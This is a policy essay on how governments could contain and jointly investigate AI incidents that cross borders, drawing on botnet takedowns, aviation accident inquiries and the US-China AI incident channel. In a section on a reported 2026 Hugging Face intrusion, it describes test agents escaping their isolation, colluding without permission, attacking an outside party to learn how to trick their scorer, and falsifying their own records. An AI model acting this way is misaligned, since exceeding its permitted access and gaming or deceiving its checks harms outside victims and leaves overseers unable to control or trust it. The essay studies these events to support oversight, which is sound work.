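In *Deputy Attorney General James Cole Delivers Remarks at Press Conference*, Cole said the operation "simply would not have been possible" without other governments and private companies. The locations of the servers support his claim, although officials tend to thank their partners on such occasions.

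The criminals quickly lost control of the infected machines, but removing the malware was slow. In July the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all of the active infected machines were contacting only the court-approved server. After about six weeks, the number of infected machines had fallen by 31 per cent.

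By then the criminals were already trying to rebuild the network. On 10 July they sent spam carrying a new version of the malware, as Krebs on Security (2014) reported. The security company Sophos found that the police and their partners still controlled the original network, so the criminals had to infect machines afresh. Evgeniy Bogachev, the Russian whom American prosecutors charged with running the network, was beyond their reach in a Black Sea resort. Nautilus reports that Russian officials had sometimes used his network for spying, which would give them a reason to protect him.

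### Emotet, 2021

Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took over its servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Eurojust put the number of servers at several hundred, and Britain's National Crime Agency put it at about 700 (WeLiveSecurity, 2021). Two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands, and investigators seized 17 others in Germany. Dutch police said they had to act simultaneously in all the countries involved (Krebs on Security, 2021).

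The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* shows most clearly how foreign help protected Americans. Police abroad, working with the FBI, replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a harmless file. Infected computers in the United States and elsewhere would then download the file during a routine Emotet update, which would cut them off from the criminals. A school in North Carolina could therefore benefit from changes foreign police made to a server that American officers had no authority to alter.

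In return, FBI agents at American embassies told authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of network addresses, held by hosting companies there, that Emotet's operators had compromised. Only about 45,000 of the roughly 1.6 million computers that appeared to be infected, or less than 3 per cent, were in the United States. Other countries therefore had more machines to clean, and the United States could not have removed Emotet's servers by helping only its own victims.

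Private companies also helped with servers that the police had not seized. Team Cymru, an American security firm, worked out which of Emotet's controllers were still active and passed the list to network operators, who blocked them. The number of active controllers fell from over 100 to zero on 26 January, according to SC Media.

On 25 April 2021 the authorities removed Emotet from all the infected computers they could reach. It returned that November, about ten months after the initial takedown in January, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on machines that TrickBot already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). New spam campaigns followed until April 2023, according to Williams's *Research follows comeback of infamous botnet Emotet* (2023).

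### Operation Endgame, from 2024

Operation Endgame is a continuing campaign against the malware that ransomware gangs use to get into networks. It began in 2022, according to Canada's federal police (RCMP, 2025), but police first acted publicly in May 2024. Fortune reported that they took down more than 100 servers, seized over 2,000 domain names and arrested four people.

Later phases often dealt with criminals who had recovered from earlier ones. In May 2025 police took down more than 300 servers and obtained arrest warrants for 20 people, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). SecuringIndustry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* reported that this phase targeted successor groups that had emerged since 2024. One target was Qakbot, malware that had infected more than 700,000 computers when seven countries disrupted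 it in 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. DanaBot, another target in May 2025, had resurfaced by November, according to TechRadar.

In November 2025 the authorities took down or disrupted 1,025 servers and arrested a suspect in Greece, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*. They removed another 326 servers in June 2026, according to ITPro's *‘This operation marked a shift in strategy’*.

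In the latest phase, in November 2026, police from nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domain names. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports 6.4 million victims, but this seems to be the number of stolen logins. Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers* attributes the logins to more than 40,000 victims. It also reports that no arrests were announced. One target was StealC, a password-stealing program that police had already hit in June. Its operators had moved some of their work to another hosting service, and police seized 102 of its servers this time.

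After the Emotet operation, John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, offered one explanation for such comebacks. He told CyberScoop reporter Lyngaas that success depends more on detaining the main suspects for a long time than on seizing their servers. Police can rarely detain suspects who live in a country that protects them.

### What the partners gained

| Partner | What it contributed | What it gained |
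|---|---|---|
| The country leading the investigation | Evidence and technical analysis | Action against servers beyond its legal reach |
| Countries hosting the servers | Searches and seizures under their own law | Evidence for their own cases and less crime on their networks |
| Countries with victims only | Clean-up at home | Lists of infected machines |
| Security companies | Analysis and monitoring of the malware | Data to protect their customers, and publicity |

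None of these accounts mentions a country asking for payment. The Netherlands did not need an inducement from the United States to seize Emotet's main servers, because the criminals were attacking Dutch victims too. Dutch investigators also found a database of stolen passwords and set up a website where people could check whether it included their email addresses.

Botnet takedowns are the clearest case of a powerful state needing foreign help and having to share information to get it. The United States has some of the world's best hackers, but it needed foreign police and judges to take over servers lawfully, and they had to know which machines to seize and why. Microsoft and US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, both tried to disrupt TrickBot without foreign police and judges, but it survived and then helped to revive Emotet.

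The United States also shared evidence when doing so was risky. In 2009 and 2010, the FBI was reading the chat messages of a gang that used an earlier version of Zeus, and passed information from them to the Ukrainian and Russian security services. In April 2010, someone who said he had seen the logs warned one of the main suspects that the FBI was watching. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the FBI, Russia, and Ukraine's failed cybercrime investigation* (2021) reports that police from five countries had planned simultaneous raids for 29 September, but Ukraine kept postponing its part and the suspect disappeared. The Russian service stopped answering. Police arrested dozens of lower-level suspects, but the three most important ones escaped.

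Jim Craig, who led the case for the FBI, said his team had always been careful about what it sent to the Russians. A government can therefore limit what it shares with a partner it distrusts, though it may get less help in return. The leak didn't end cooperation with Ukraine, whose police took part in the operations against Gameover Zeus and Emotet.

In these cases the FBI was disclosing the crimes of foreign gangs, so it had no reason to be embarrassed. But a government that asked for help with an escaped American model would have to admit that an American company had lost control of it. R in the earlier model was therefore small for the botnet takedowns and could be large for an AI incident.

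Botnet investigators also did not tell most victims what they knew until the raids. The police in Operation Endgame worked for about two years before their first public action, and a general warning during that time would have prompted the criminals to move their servers. Investigators shared evidence with the countries whose help they needed well before they informed everyone at risk.

### Shutting down an AI system abroad

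Several parts of the method for taking down botnets would help on the first night of the hypothetical case, when a copy of the agent is running in Brazil.

Hosting companies could disconnect a suspicious machine. During the Emotet operation, the FBI alerted more than 20 hosting companies in the United States, so such contact is routine. For urgent police requests, the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States, Portugal and Brazil have all joined, requires every member to keep a contact point open day and night. One member can ask another to preserve the data on a server before a formal request for evidence arrives. Preserving data doesn't stop a program from running, so prosecutors would also need orders to disconnect a machine. They could draft these in advance and leave a judge to fill in the addresses and check the grounds.

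#### Speed

Botnet takedowns are far too slow to copy directly when responding to a stolen or escaped AI model. Gameover Zeus appeared around September 2011 and operated for more than two and a half years before the authorities disrupted it. Investigators can accept such delays because a premature raid may waste the whole effort. With a stolen or escaped model, each day of preparation gives the copy more time to do harm or spread, and governments would have no time to negotiate a date for a joint raid. They would have to agree on the division of work before an incident, then act on the first server they found, even if they suspected there were others.

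#### No single controller

Seizing a few servers can disable a botnet because hundreds of thousands of infected machines get their commands from them. A developer can likewise stop an AI agent from home if the agent runs on the developer's computers and only acts through machines abroad. Foreign authorities would then mainly have to remove what the agent had left behind.

A copy of an AI model that runs on its own in Brazil does not need instructions from California, so the authorities could not stop it by redirecting its requests to a safe server, as they can with a botnet. They would have to find every copy and switch it off. There should be far fewer copies than there are infected machines in a botnet, since a large model needs expensive hardware. But a takedown that missed one copy might achieve little, whereas the Gameover Zeus operation succeeded against the original network even though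 most of the infected machines still carried the malware.

#### States that shelter the servers

Bogachev is safe in Russia because the government there has no wish to help. If the copy were on a server in a country like that, the United States could have its own internet providers block the traffic, as it did with the Russian domain names in 2014. Portugal's hospitals would remain exposed until Portugal blocked the traffic too, and it would need the server's address to do that. So when one host country refuses to cooperate, the home state has to inform more governments if it wants to contain the system.

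#### Revealing the model

An unreleased American model might be among the most valuable files in the world, whereas Emotet's software had no secrets that the United States wanted to keep. Brazilian police who seized the server would have a copy of the model, so Washington might prefer to say nothing, or to have American hackers secretly delete the files. Hacking the server would violate Brazilian sovereignty, and it could fail if someone had already moved the copy.

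The request need not reveal much. Brazilian police would need the server's address, the time of the transfer, evidence of a crime and a digital fingerprint of the files, which identifies them without showing what they contain. A judge might ask for more, but could hear it in private. Governments could agree in advance that police would disconnect and seal the machine, then supervise the developer's staff as they erased the model. The police could keep the records of what the machine had done and who had paid for the server. In the Gameover Zeus operation, investigators similarly collected the network addresses of infected machines but never looked at the owners' files, according to the Justice Department. These arrangements would not help with an open-weight model, which anyone could download again.

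### How much disclosure the need for help would bring

If the copy can only be stopped in Brazil, the US government gains by telling Brazil early. In the earlier model's first example, the government needed a payment of 45 to report when outside help was worth 10. If the seizure were worth 55 or more, the government would report without any payment. If officials thought the Brazilian police had only an even chance of stopping the copy, success would have to be worth 110. That chance would shrink with every hour of delay, while chips would be just as useful a month later.

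The US government might still avoid the disclosure by leaving the matter to the company. A Californian developer can write directly to a Brazilian hosting firm, as OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, and an honest firm might disconnect the server the same day. That would help contain the incident, but both governments might remain unaware of it. The argument for disclosure is strongest when the hosting firm refuses, doesn't answer or needs a court order.

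Even if the United States asked the Brazilian government for help, Portugal might not be warned. The United States needs Brazil's police to stop the copy, but it doesn't need help from the Portuguese hospitals. Washington would also find it easier to tell one police force in confidence than to tell every affected country. Host states could solve this by attaching a condition to their help. Brazil could promise to disconnect a server within hours at the request of any government that had signed an agreement, on condition that it could immediately pass the network addresses to other countries at risk. In the botnet cases, CERTs distributed such addresses to victims' countries, but only after the police had taken control of the servers. With an escaped agent, the addresses would have to go out the same night.

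## Joint investigation as evidence that an incident was an accident

A government that receives a list of hostile network addresses may conclude that it is under attack. Suppose the hospital group in the invented case is in Shanghai instead of Portugal. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to the rented server in Brazil and find a Californian company's model running on it. The US government says that the agent escaped from a test, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack.

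The victim's own records may not show whether an incident was an accident. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the target of an AI agent sees the agent's requests but not who deployed it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI may make confident attribution impossible and could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps. Governments seem to share some of this worry. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the American dialogue with China on AI was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

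A joint investigation could produce evidence that other governments would believe. The United States has plenty of good investigators, but if they alone concluded that an American system had misbehaved by accident, few people in Beijing would be convinced. Foreign participation would therefore give the United States credibility that it could not get from more compute.

### When opening the records proves something

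In economics, signalling means revealing a hidden fact by taking an action that only some people would find worthwhile. Here, the home state knows whether it ordered the attack, and other governments don't. The home state can either let foreign investigators examine the records or refuse.

Suppose that being believed is worth 60 to the home state, in the same invented units as before. Opening the records costs an innocent state 20, in staff time and minor embarrassment. It costs a guilty state 200, because the records contain the order to attack. The innocent state gains 40 by opening them. The guilty state would lose at least 140, so it refuses, and other governments can tell the two apart. The signal works when the value of being believed lies between the two costs:

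cost to an innocent state < value of being believed < cost to a guilty state

Now suppose the records also reveal what an unreleased model can do and how American intelligence monitors foreign networks. The innocent state might then lose 80 by opening them, for a net loss of 20. It would therefore refuse too, so a refusal would not show whether a state is innocent.

| Cost to an innocent state | Cost to a guilty state | Who opens the records | What others can conclude |
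|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | Only the innocent state | Opening shows innocence, refusal shows guilt |
| 80 | 200 | Neither | Nothing |
| 20 | 40 | Both | Nothing |

The last row describes a guilty state that can choose which records to show. It removes the damaging ones, so opening the rest does it little harm.

Other governments won't know how damaging it would be for a state to reveal its secrets. Suppose they initially think guilt and innocence equally likely, and half of all innocent states have secrets that would make them refuse a joint investigation. A refusal then raises the chance of guilt only from 50 to 67 per cent, which is a weak basis for sanctions and a much weaker one for a military response.

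The prospect of a convincing inquiry could also make a government more willing to report an incident. In the earlier example, a state needed a payment of 45 to report. Suppose that fear of looking like an attacker accounts for 60 of the 100 units it would lose by reporting, and that an inquiry would remove this loss but add one of 20. The necessary payment falls to 17. If the inquiry would convince others only when the state had reported at once, the payment falls to 5. This condition would be reasonable, because a state that waited would have had time to alter its records.

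But an inquiry mainly reduces the suspicion that arises when others know about the incident. A government that expects nobody to notice can avoid suspicion by saying nothing, so the offer would have most effect where somebody abroad has already seen the intrusion.

### Annex 13 and aircraft accidents

Governments already have a routine for investigating accidents that involve several countries. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which dates from 1951, normally puts the state where an aircraft crashed in charge of the inquiry. The states that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft can each appoint an "accredited representative", who may:

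- visit the scene and examine the wreckage
- suggest questions for witnesses
- see all relevant evidence and attend the reading of the flight recorders
- join meetings about the causes
- comment on the draft report, and have the comments attached if the lead state rejects them

Other countries whose citizens died can send an expert with narrower rights.

Several rules make openness less risky for the lead state. The representatives may not disclose what they learn without its consent, and the rules restrict the release of cockpit recordings. The inquiry's only stated purpose is to prevent accidents, so it does not assign blame or liability. Because the right to take part exists before any crash, a foreign government can join the inquiry without accusing anyone. A lead state that excludes a representative is visibly breaking a routine it accepted.

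Governments can still disagree about an incident after foreign experts have had access to the evidence. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed 176 people. Iran denied it for three days, then called it a mistake. Experts from several countries attended the reading of the recorders in Paris that July, but the recorders could not show why an Iranian crew on the ground had fired. In its final report Iran blamed human error, and Ukraine and Canada rejected the report as inadequate. A Canadian forensic team later reported finding no evidence of premeditation, but held Iran responsible for recklessness. Foreign governments may accept that nobody ordered an attack and still want to know who let it happen.

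In an AI version, a different country would need access to the evidence. After a crash, the lead state usually has the wreckage, and the manufacturer's country asks to see it. After an AI incident, the most important records are usually on the developer's computers, so in the altered example China would need a standing place in an inquiry in California.

### The recorders of Korean Air Lines Flight 007

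On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which was flying from Alaska to Seoul with 269 people on board. The airliner had strayed hundreds of kilometres off course, into Soviet airspace. The Soviet Union claimed it was on an American spying mission. South Korea and the United States said the crew had made a mistake.

The flight recorders could help settle this. Soviet searchers secretly recovered them that autumn, while Soviet ships pretended to keep searching. In December Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, and Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, advised the Soviet leadership to keep the find secret because Western governments could use the data to support their own account. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body responsible for Annex 13, had to finish its 1983 report without the recorders.

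Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, made the secret papers public in 1992, and Russia gave ICAO the tapes in January 1993. Moscow, which had called the flight's course deliberate, had held the tapes for nearly ten years. The new inquiry concluded that the course was a mistake, finding that the autopilot had not been following the programmed route and that the crew had failed to notice this for more than five hours.

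The same thing could happen with AI. If Chinese police obtained the server with the copied agent, its logs might show that nobody was directing the agent. But if Beijing wanted to keep accusing Washington, it could withhold the logs. Rules for a joint inquiry would therefore have to bind the affected state as well as the home state.

Other governments also could not draw any conclusion from Moscow's refusal, because they did not know it had the recorders. Outsiders may likewise not know what records an AI developer keeps. Developers could publish a list of these records in advance, without the contents, so that others would notice if one were missing.

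### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, which would mean Moscow was breaking the 1972 treaty against biological weapons.

The Soviet anthrax leak was an accident, but the government could not prove that without opening records that would expose a banned weapons programme. A military AI accident could put a government in a similar position.

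Moscow instead shared selected evidence. Soviet officials gave the tainted-meat account to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, when he visited Moscow in 1986. In 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States and presented cases and autopsy pictures to American scientists. Meselson and several others found the explanation plausible, but they had not been able to work in Sverdlovsk, and the KGB had confiscated hospital records.

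Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city, where two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from the KGB. The team also interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the laboratory on a single day, 2 April. Sheep and cows had died in villages further along the same line. The team published its findings in 1994, 15 years after the leak.

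Meselson was a capable investigator on both occasions, but only in 1992 could he look for evidence that the state had not chosen. An inquiry that depends on selected evidence may be worse than none, because outside experts' reputations make a false account more credible.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to isolate them, worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For five days, the public knew that an AI system had attacked Hugging Face but not whose system it was. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*,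 call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems on their own from start to finish.

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that people cannot fully trust. Their report and OpenAI's technical report came out on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI found the connection.

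#### What the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their access in unusual detail.

| Evidence | Access |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 1.2 million entries from the main message board |
| Agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, which OpenAI selected |
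| OpenAI's staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The main model involved | None, and OpenAI said its own researchers had none either |
| OpenAI's computer systems | No direct access, but the investigators could request data |

The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. It took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free use of an AI model for the analysis. That is less than OpenAI was spending each day searching its old logs.

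It mattered that the visits lasted longer than the two days OpenAI had planned. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators questioned how complete these were, it provided a much larger set. The new material corrected some basic misunderstandings. For example, the investigators had thought a recurring name on the message board referred to a phase of a project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name for itself.

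To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. The transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. This is a good test for accidental omissions, but it would be less useful against a dishonest company. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and a dishonest company could remove an agent from both.

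#### What they concluded about motive

The test gave each agent a piece of software to break into and a hidden code to retrieve as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible by the permitted method. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents soon worked out how to generate the codes without doing the tasks, but expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The scorer did not check the transcripts for cheating, so the agents gained nothing.

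OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently, calling the search for solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. It also reports that many agents kept going because they misunderstood the scorer, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. OpenAI's figures support the general explanation. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A person planning an attack on Hugging Face would have had no reason to produce that pattern.

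The agents' instructions are even more relevant to a foreign government. Each agent was told to use only one specified weakness in its target, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. OpenAI says that no human directed these actions. The outside investigators' findings are consistent with this, although they did not directly ask, in any of their seven questions, whether a person had wanted the attack.

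Some agents also falsified parts of their own records. In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents' written reasoning suggests they did this to fool the scorer. Greenblatt's summary (2026), also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Investigators who saw the altered records without the reasoning might have concluded that an attacker was covering its tracks.

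#### The limits they state

OpenAI set the period under investigation, which formally ran from 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the data dated from 7 July or later. The agents had used message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued until 19 July. Wijk and colleagues also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of the company's own investigation or how training had produced the behaviour.

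These limits exclude the facts a suspicious government would most want to know. OpenAI reports that one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance. The tests restarted two days later. According to the published scope, no outsider has checked this account of who knew what. If the target had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have asked whether someone had deliberately left the way out open.

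OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version included more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and the company allowed 30 in the public version. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but say that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their judgements about drafting and redaction.

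The evidence also has weaknesses. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. As far as the team could tell, these were all small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out that agents had successfully tampered with other records. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

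A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have editorial independence and access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes. That is a fair standard for serious incidents, but the terms were far more open than those of an ordinary company inquiry, and OpenAI accepted them voluntarily within ten days of discovering its role.

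But this investigation would probably fail as a signal to a rival state. In the example above, the signal works only if a guilty party's cost stays over 60. A guilty party that can set the dates, choose the records and edit the report could probably cut its cost well below that.

### What a joint AI inquiry would need to see

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
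| Instructions and test set-up | Did a person choose the target? | Comparison with the agents' transcripts |
| Complete logs of the agents' actions and reasoning | What did the agents do, and what reasons did they give? | The victim's own logs |
| Records from hosting companies and internet providers | Where did stolen data go? | These companies are often in other countries |
| Staff messages and earlier security reports | Who knew that the agents could escape? | Separate interviews |
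| The model | Does it do the same again under the same conditions? | Investigators run the test themselves |
| Government contacts with the developer | Did an official ask for the attack? | Very little |

The agents' reasoning is useful but can mislead. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recommends treating it as a model's account of itself, because research has found that such explanations can be unfaithful. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic attributed four incidents in which its models had affected outsiders during hacking exercises mostly to operational failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing this. Its view of which agents had acted never changed. A government can therefore say quite early whose system was responsible, but should be much slower to announce why.

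The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported METR's argument that inquiries should also establish how a model's motives arose in training. Knowing this would help prevent a repeat, but a foreign government mainly needs to know whether a person intended the harm.

Rerunning the test could support a claim of accident if investigators have the same model and set-up. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, so a handful of uneventful reruns would not prove that a government had lied. Reproducing the escape would not rule out intent either, because a hostile government could pick a model that it knew was likely to escape and deliberately isolate it badly. The staff messages would be the best evidence that it had not done so.

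The hardest thing to prove is that no intelligence agency was involved, because no government will open all its secret files to show that it gave no order. Investigators could look for indirect signs, such as whether the agent took anything a spy would want and whether the data went anywhere except to other agents. Their findings could make a deliberate attack look very unlikely, which may be enough to calm a crisis.

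### Keeping the secrets

Protection for secrets has to reduce an innocent state's loss from opening its records without making it much easier for a guilty state to open its own. If it cut the innocent state's loss from 80 to 40 and the guilty state's from 200 to 150, again only the innocent state would open its records. A general right to remove sensitive passages would reduce both losses, and might reduce the guilty state's more. Instead, an independent referee accepted by both governments could decide on each removal.

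The Hugging Face report has a fuller private version and a shorter public one. A joint inquiry could also produce two versions and give the fuller one only to named officials. Foreign investigators could also work on the developer's premises, on computers without an internet connection, much as readers of confidential evidence did in the World Trade Organization dispute over Boeing and Airbus. They would have to choose the records themselves, but even a random sample would make it risky for the home state to doctor any of them.

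The choice of investigators would also affect how willing developers are to admit them. OpenAI would be very reluctant to admit Chinese government experts, and a Chinese developer would be just as reluctant to admit American ones. Each government could name one investigator from a third country, and those two could choose a chair. Britain's AISI has the necessary experience with American models, although Beijing might consider it too close to Washington. Few other countries have people who could do the work, so governments that want neutral investigators would have to train them before an incident.

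On the first night, a developer could protect its records against later suspicion by sending digital fingerprints of its logs to the affected government. It could then hand over the logs later, under agreed conditions. Because altering a file changes its fingerprint, matching fingerprints would prove that nobody had changed the logs in the meantime. They would not show that the list of files was complete, or that the agents had not falsified the logs earlier. But fingerprints take almost no effort to send, and they are more useful the sooner the developer sends them.

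Governments would need to settle these arrangements in advance. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) includes "post-incident consultation and review" among the functions of a standing dialogue, whereas *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh) would keep attribution out of the incident channel itself. An advance agreement would also make refusal more informative, because a government would have fewer innocent reasons to keep investigators out once the rules protected most secrets.

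### Evidence for the first night

Even a quick inquiry takes weeks, but the affected government has to decide within hours whether to treat the intrusion as an attack. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a hypothetical US military system malfunctioning in the South China Sea, where Washington might want to tell Chinese forces that the system's behaviour is unintended. An assurance without evidence would do little to convince them.

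A detailed warning would be stronger evidence of an accident, because it would undermine a deliberate attack. If Washington gave Beijing the agent's network addresses, described its methods and asked Brazil to disconnect the server, it would be ending the operation. A state that wanted the agent inside the Shanghai hospitals would not do that.

This evidence weakens as time passes. An attacker that has already copied the patient records loses little by revealing the addresses, so a warning that arrives a month late gives almost no evidence about intent. The evidence would also be weak if the attacker had several agents, because it could reveal one to protect the others. The affected government could reduce that doubt by checking whether the intrusions stopped after it blocked the addresses.

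## Warnings exchanged for warnings: the US-China incident channel

An American official who wanted to warn Beijing in early December 2026 about the agent in the Shanghai hospitals would have no publicly announced office to call. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for such warnings, the only agreement of its kind between frontier states. Each government appears to have offered only its own warnings in return for the other's.

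### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the channel did not continue after the change of US administration. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials. Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and each government then published its own summary, both of which are quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

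| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

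"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two governments promised much the same thing. Both wrote that they had agreed to establish the channel, but they still had to set it up.

Neither summary defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

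Bessent has given the fullest account of what Washington wants. In September he told CNBC that the two sides would start discussing protocols to agree on the leading dangers. He named uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. On 10 November he said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

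Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

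The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from a Taiwanese news group that seems to be the only public source for the date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as planned for that month. A week after the reported date, neither government seems to have announced any result. Officials may have met quietly or postponed the round. The lack of news is a little surprising, because Bessent discussed the September talks on television the next day. Public information about the channel's rules therefore remains as vague as it was in September.

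### No payment, but a place to ask for one

There is no sign that either country attached an inducement to the channel. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Washington kept chip export controls out of its proposal. The September summit also produced a two-month extension of the trade truce and a Chinese promise to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but neither government is known to have tied these to AI warnings.

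Beijing objected to Washington's November limits on rented chips, but three days after the rule came out Xi called on both countries to communicate more about AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). So Beijing did not publicly make the AI talks conditional on chips. This is only modest evidence that China would send warnings without getting something in return, since calling for communication is much easier than admitting that a Chinese model has escaped.

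Holding the AI talks within trade negotiations could make it easier to demand something in return for warnings later. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who led the dialogue, also negotiate tariffs. Officials who exchange tariff cuts for coal purchases may well treat a warning system as one more thing to trade. The trade truce runs out in January, and its collapse could also end the AI talks.

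### A design without payment

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research organisation, had published a provisional design for a channel before the September agreement. In it, Elmgren and Koh propose an arrangement with these features:

- Only the United States and China take part, which keeps coordination simple.
- The channel carries technical facts about incidents, and nobody can enforce a duty to use it.
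- Neither country gains an "asymmetric advantage" from it.
- Civilian agencies run it, because military contacts are more likely to break down in a political dispute.
- Staff exchange routine messages between emergencies, so that they know the procedure when they need it.
- It covers dangers that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft of models by non-state groups.

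The State Department could lead for the United States, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests models from American developers. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, set up in the 1980s to exchange arms-control notifications with the Soviet Union. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and has direct access to senior leaders. Whichever agencies are chosen, specialists would have to take over the daily work, such as reading an agent's logs at night, from the treasury secretary and vice-premier who have led the talks so far.

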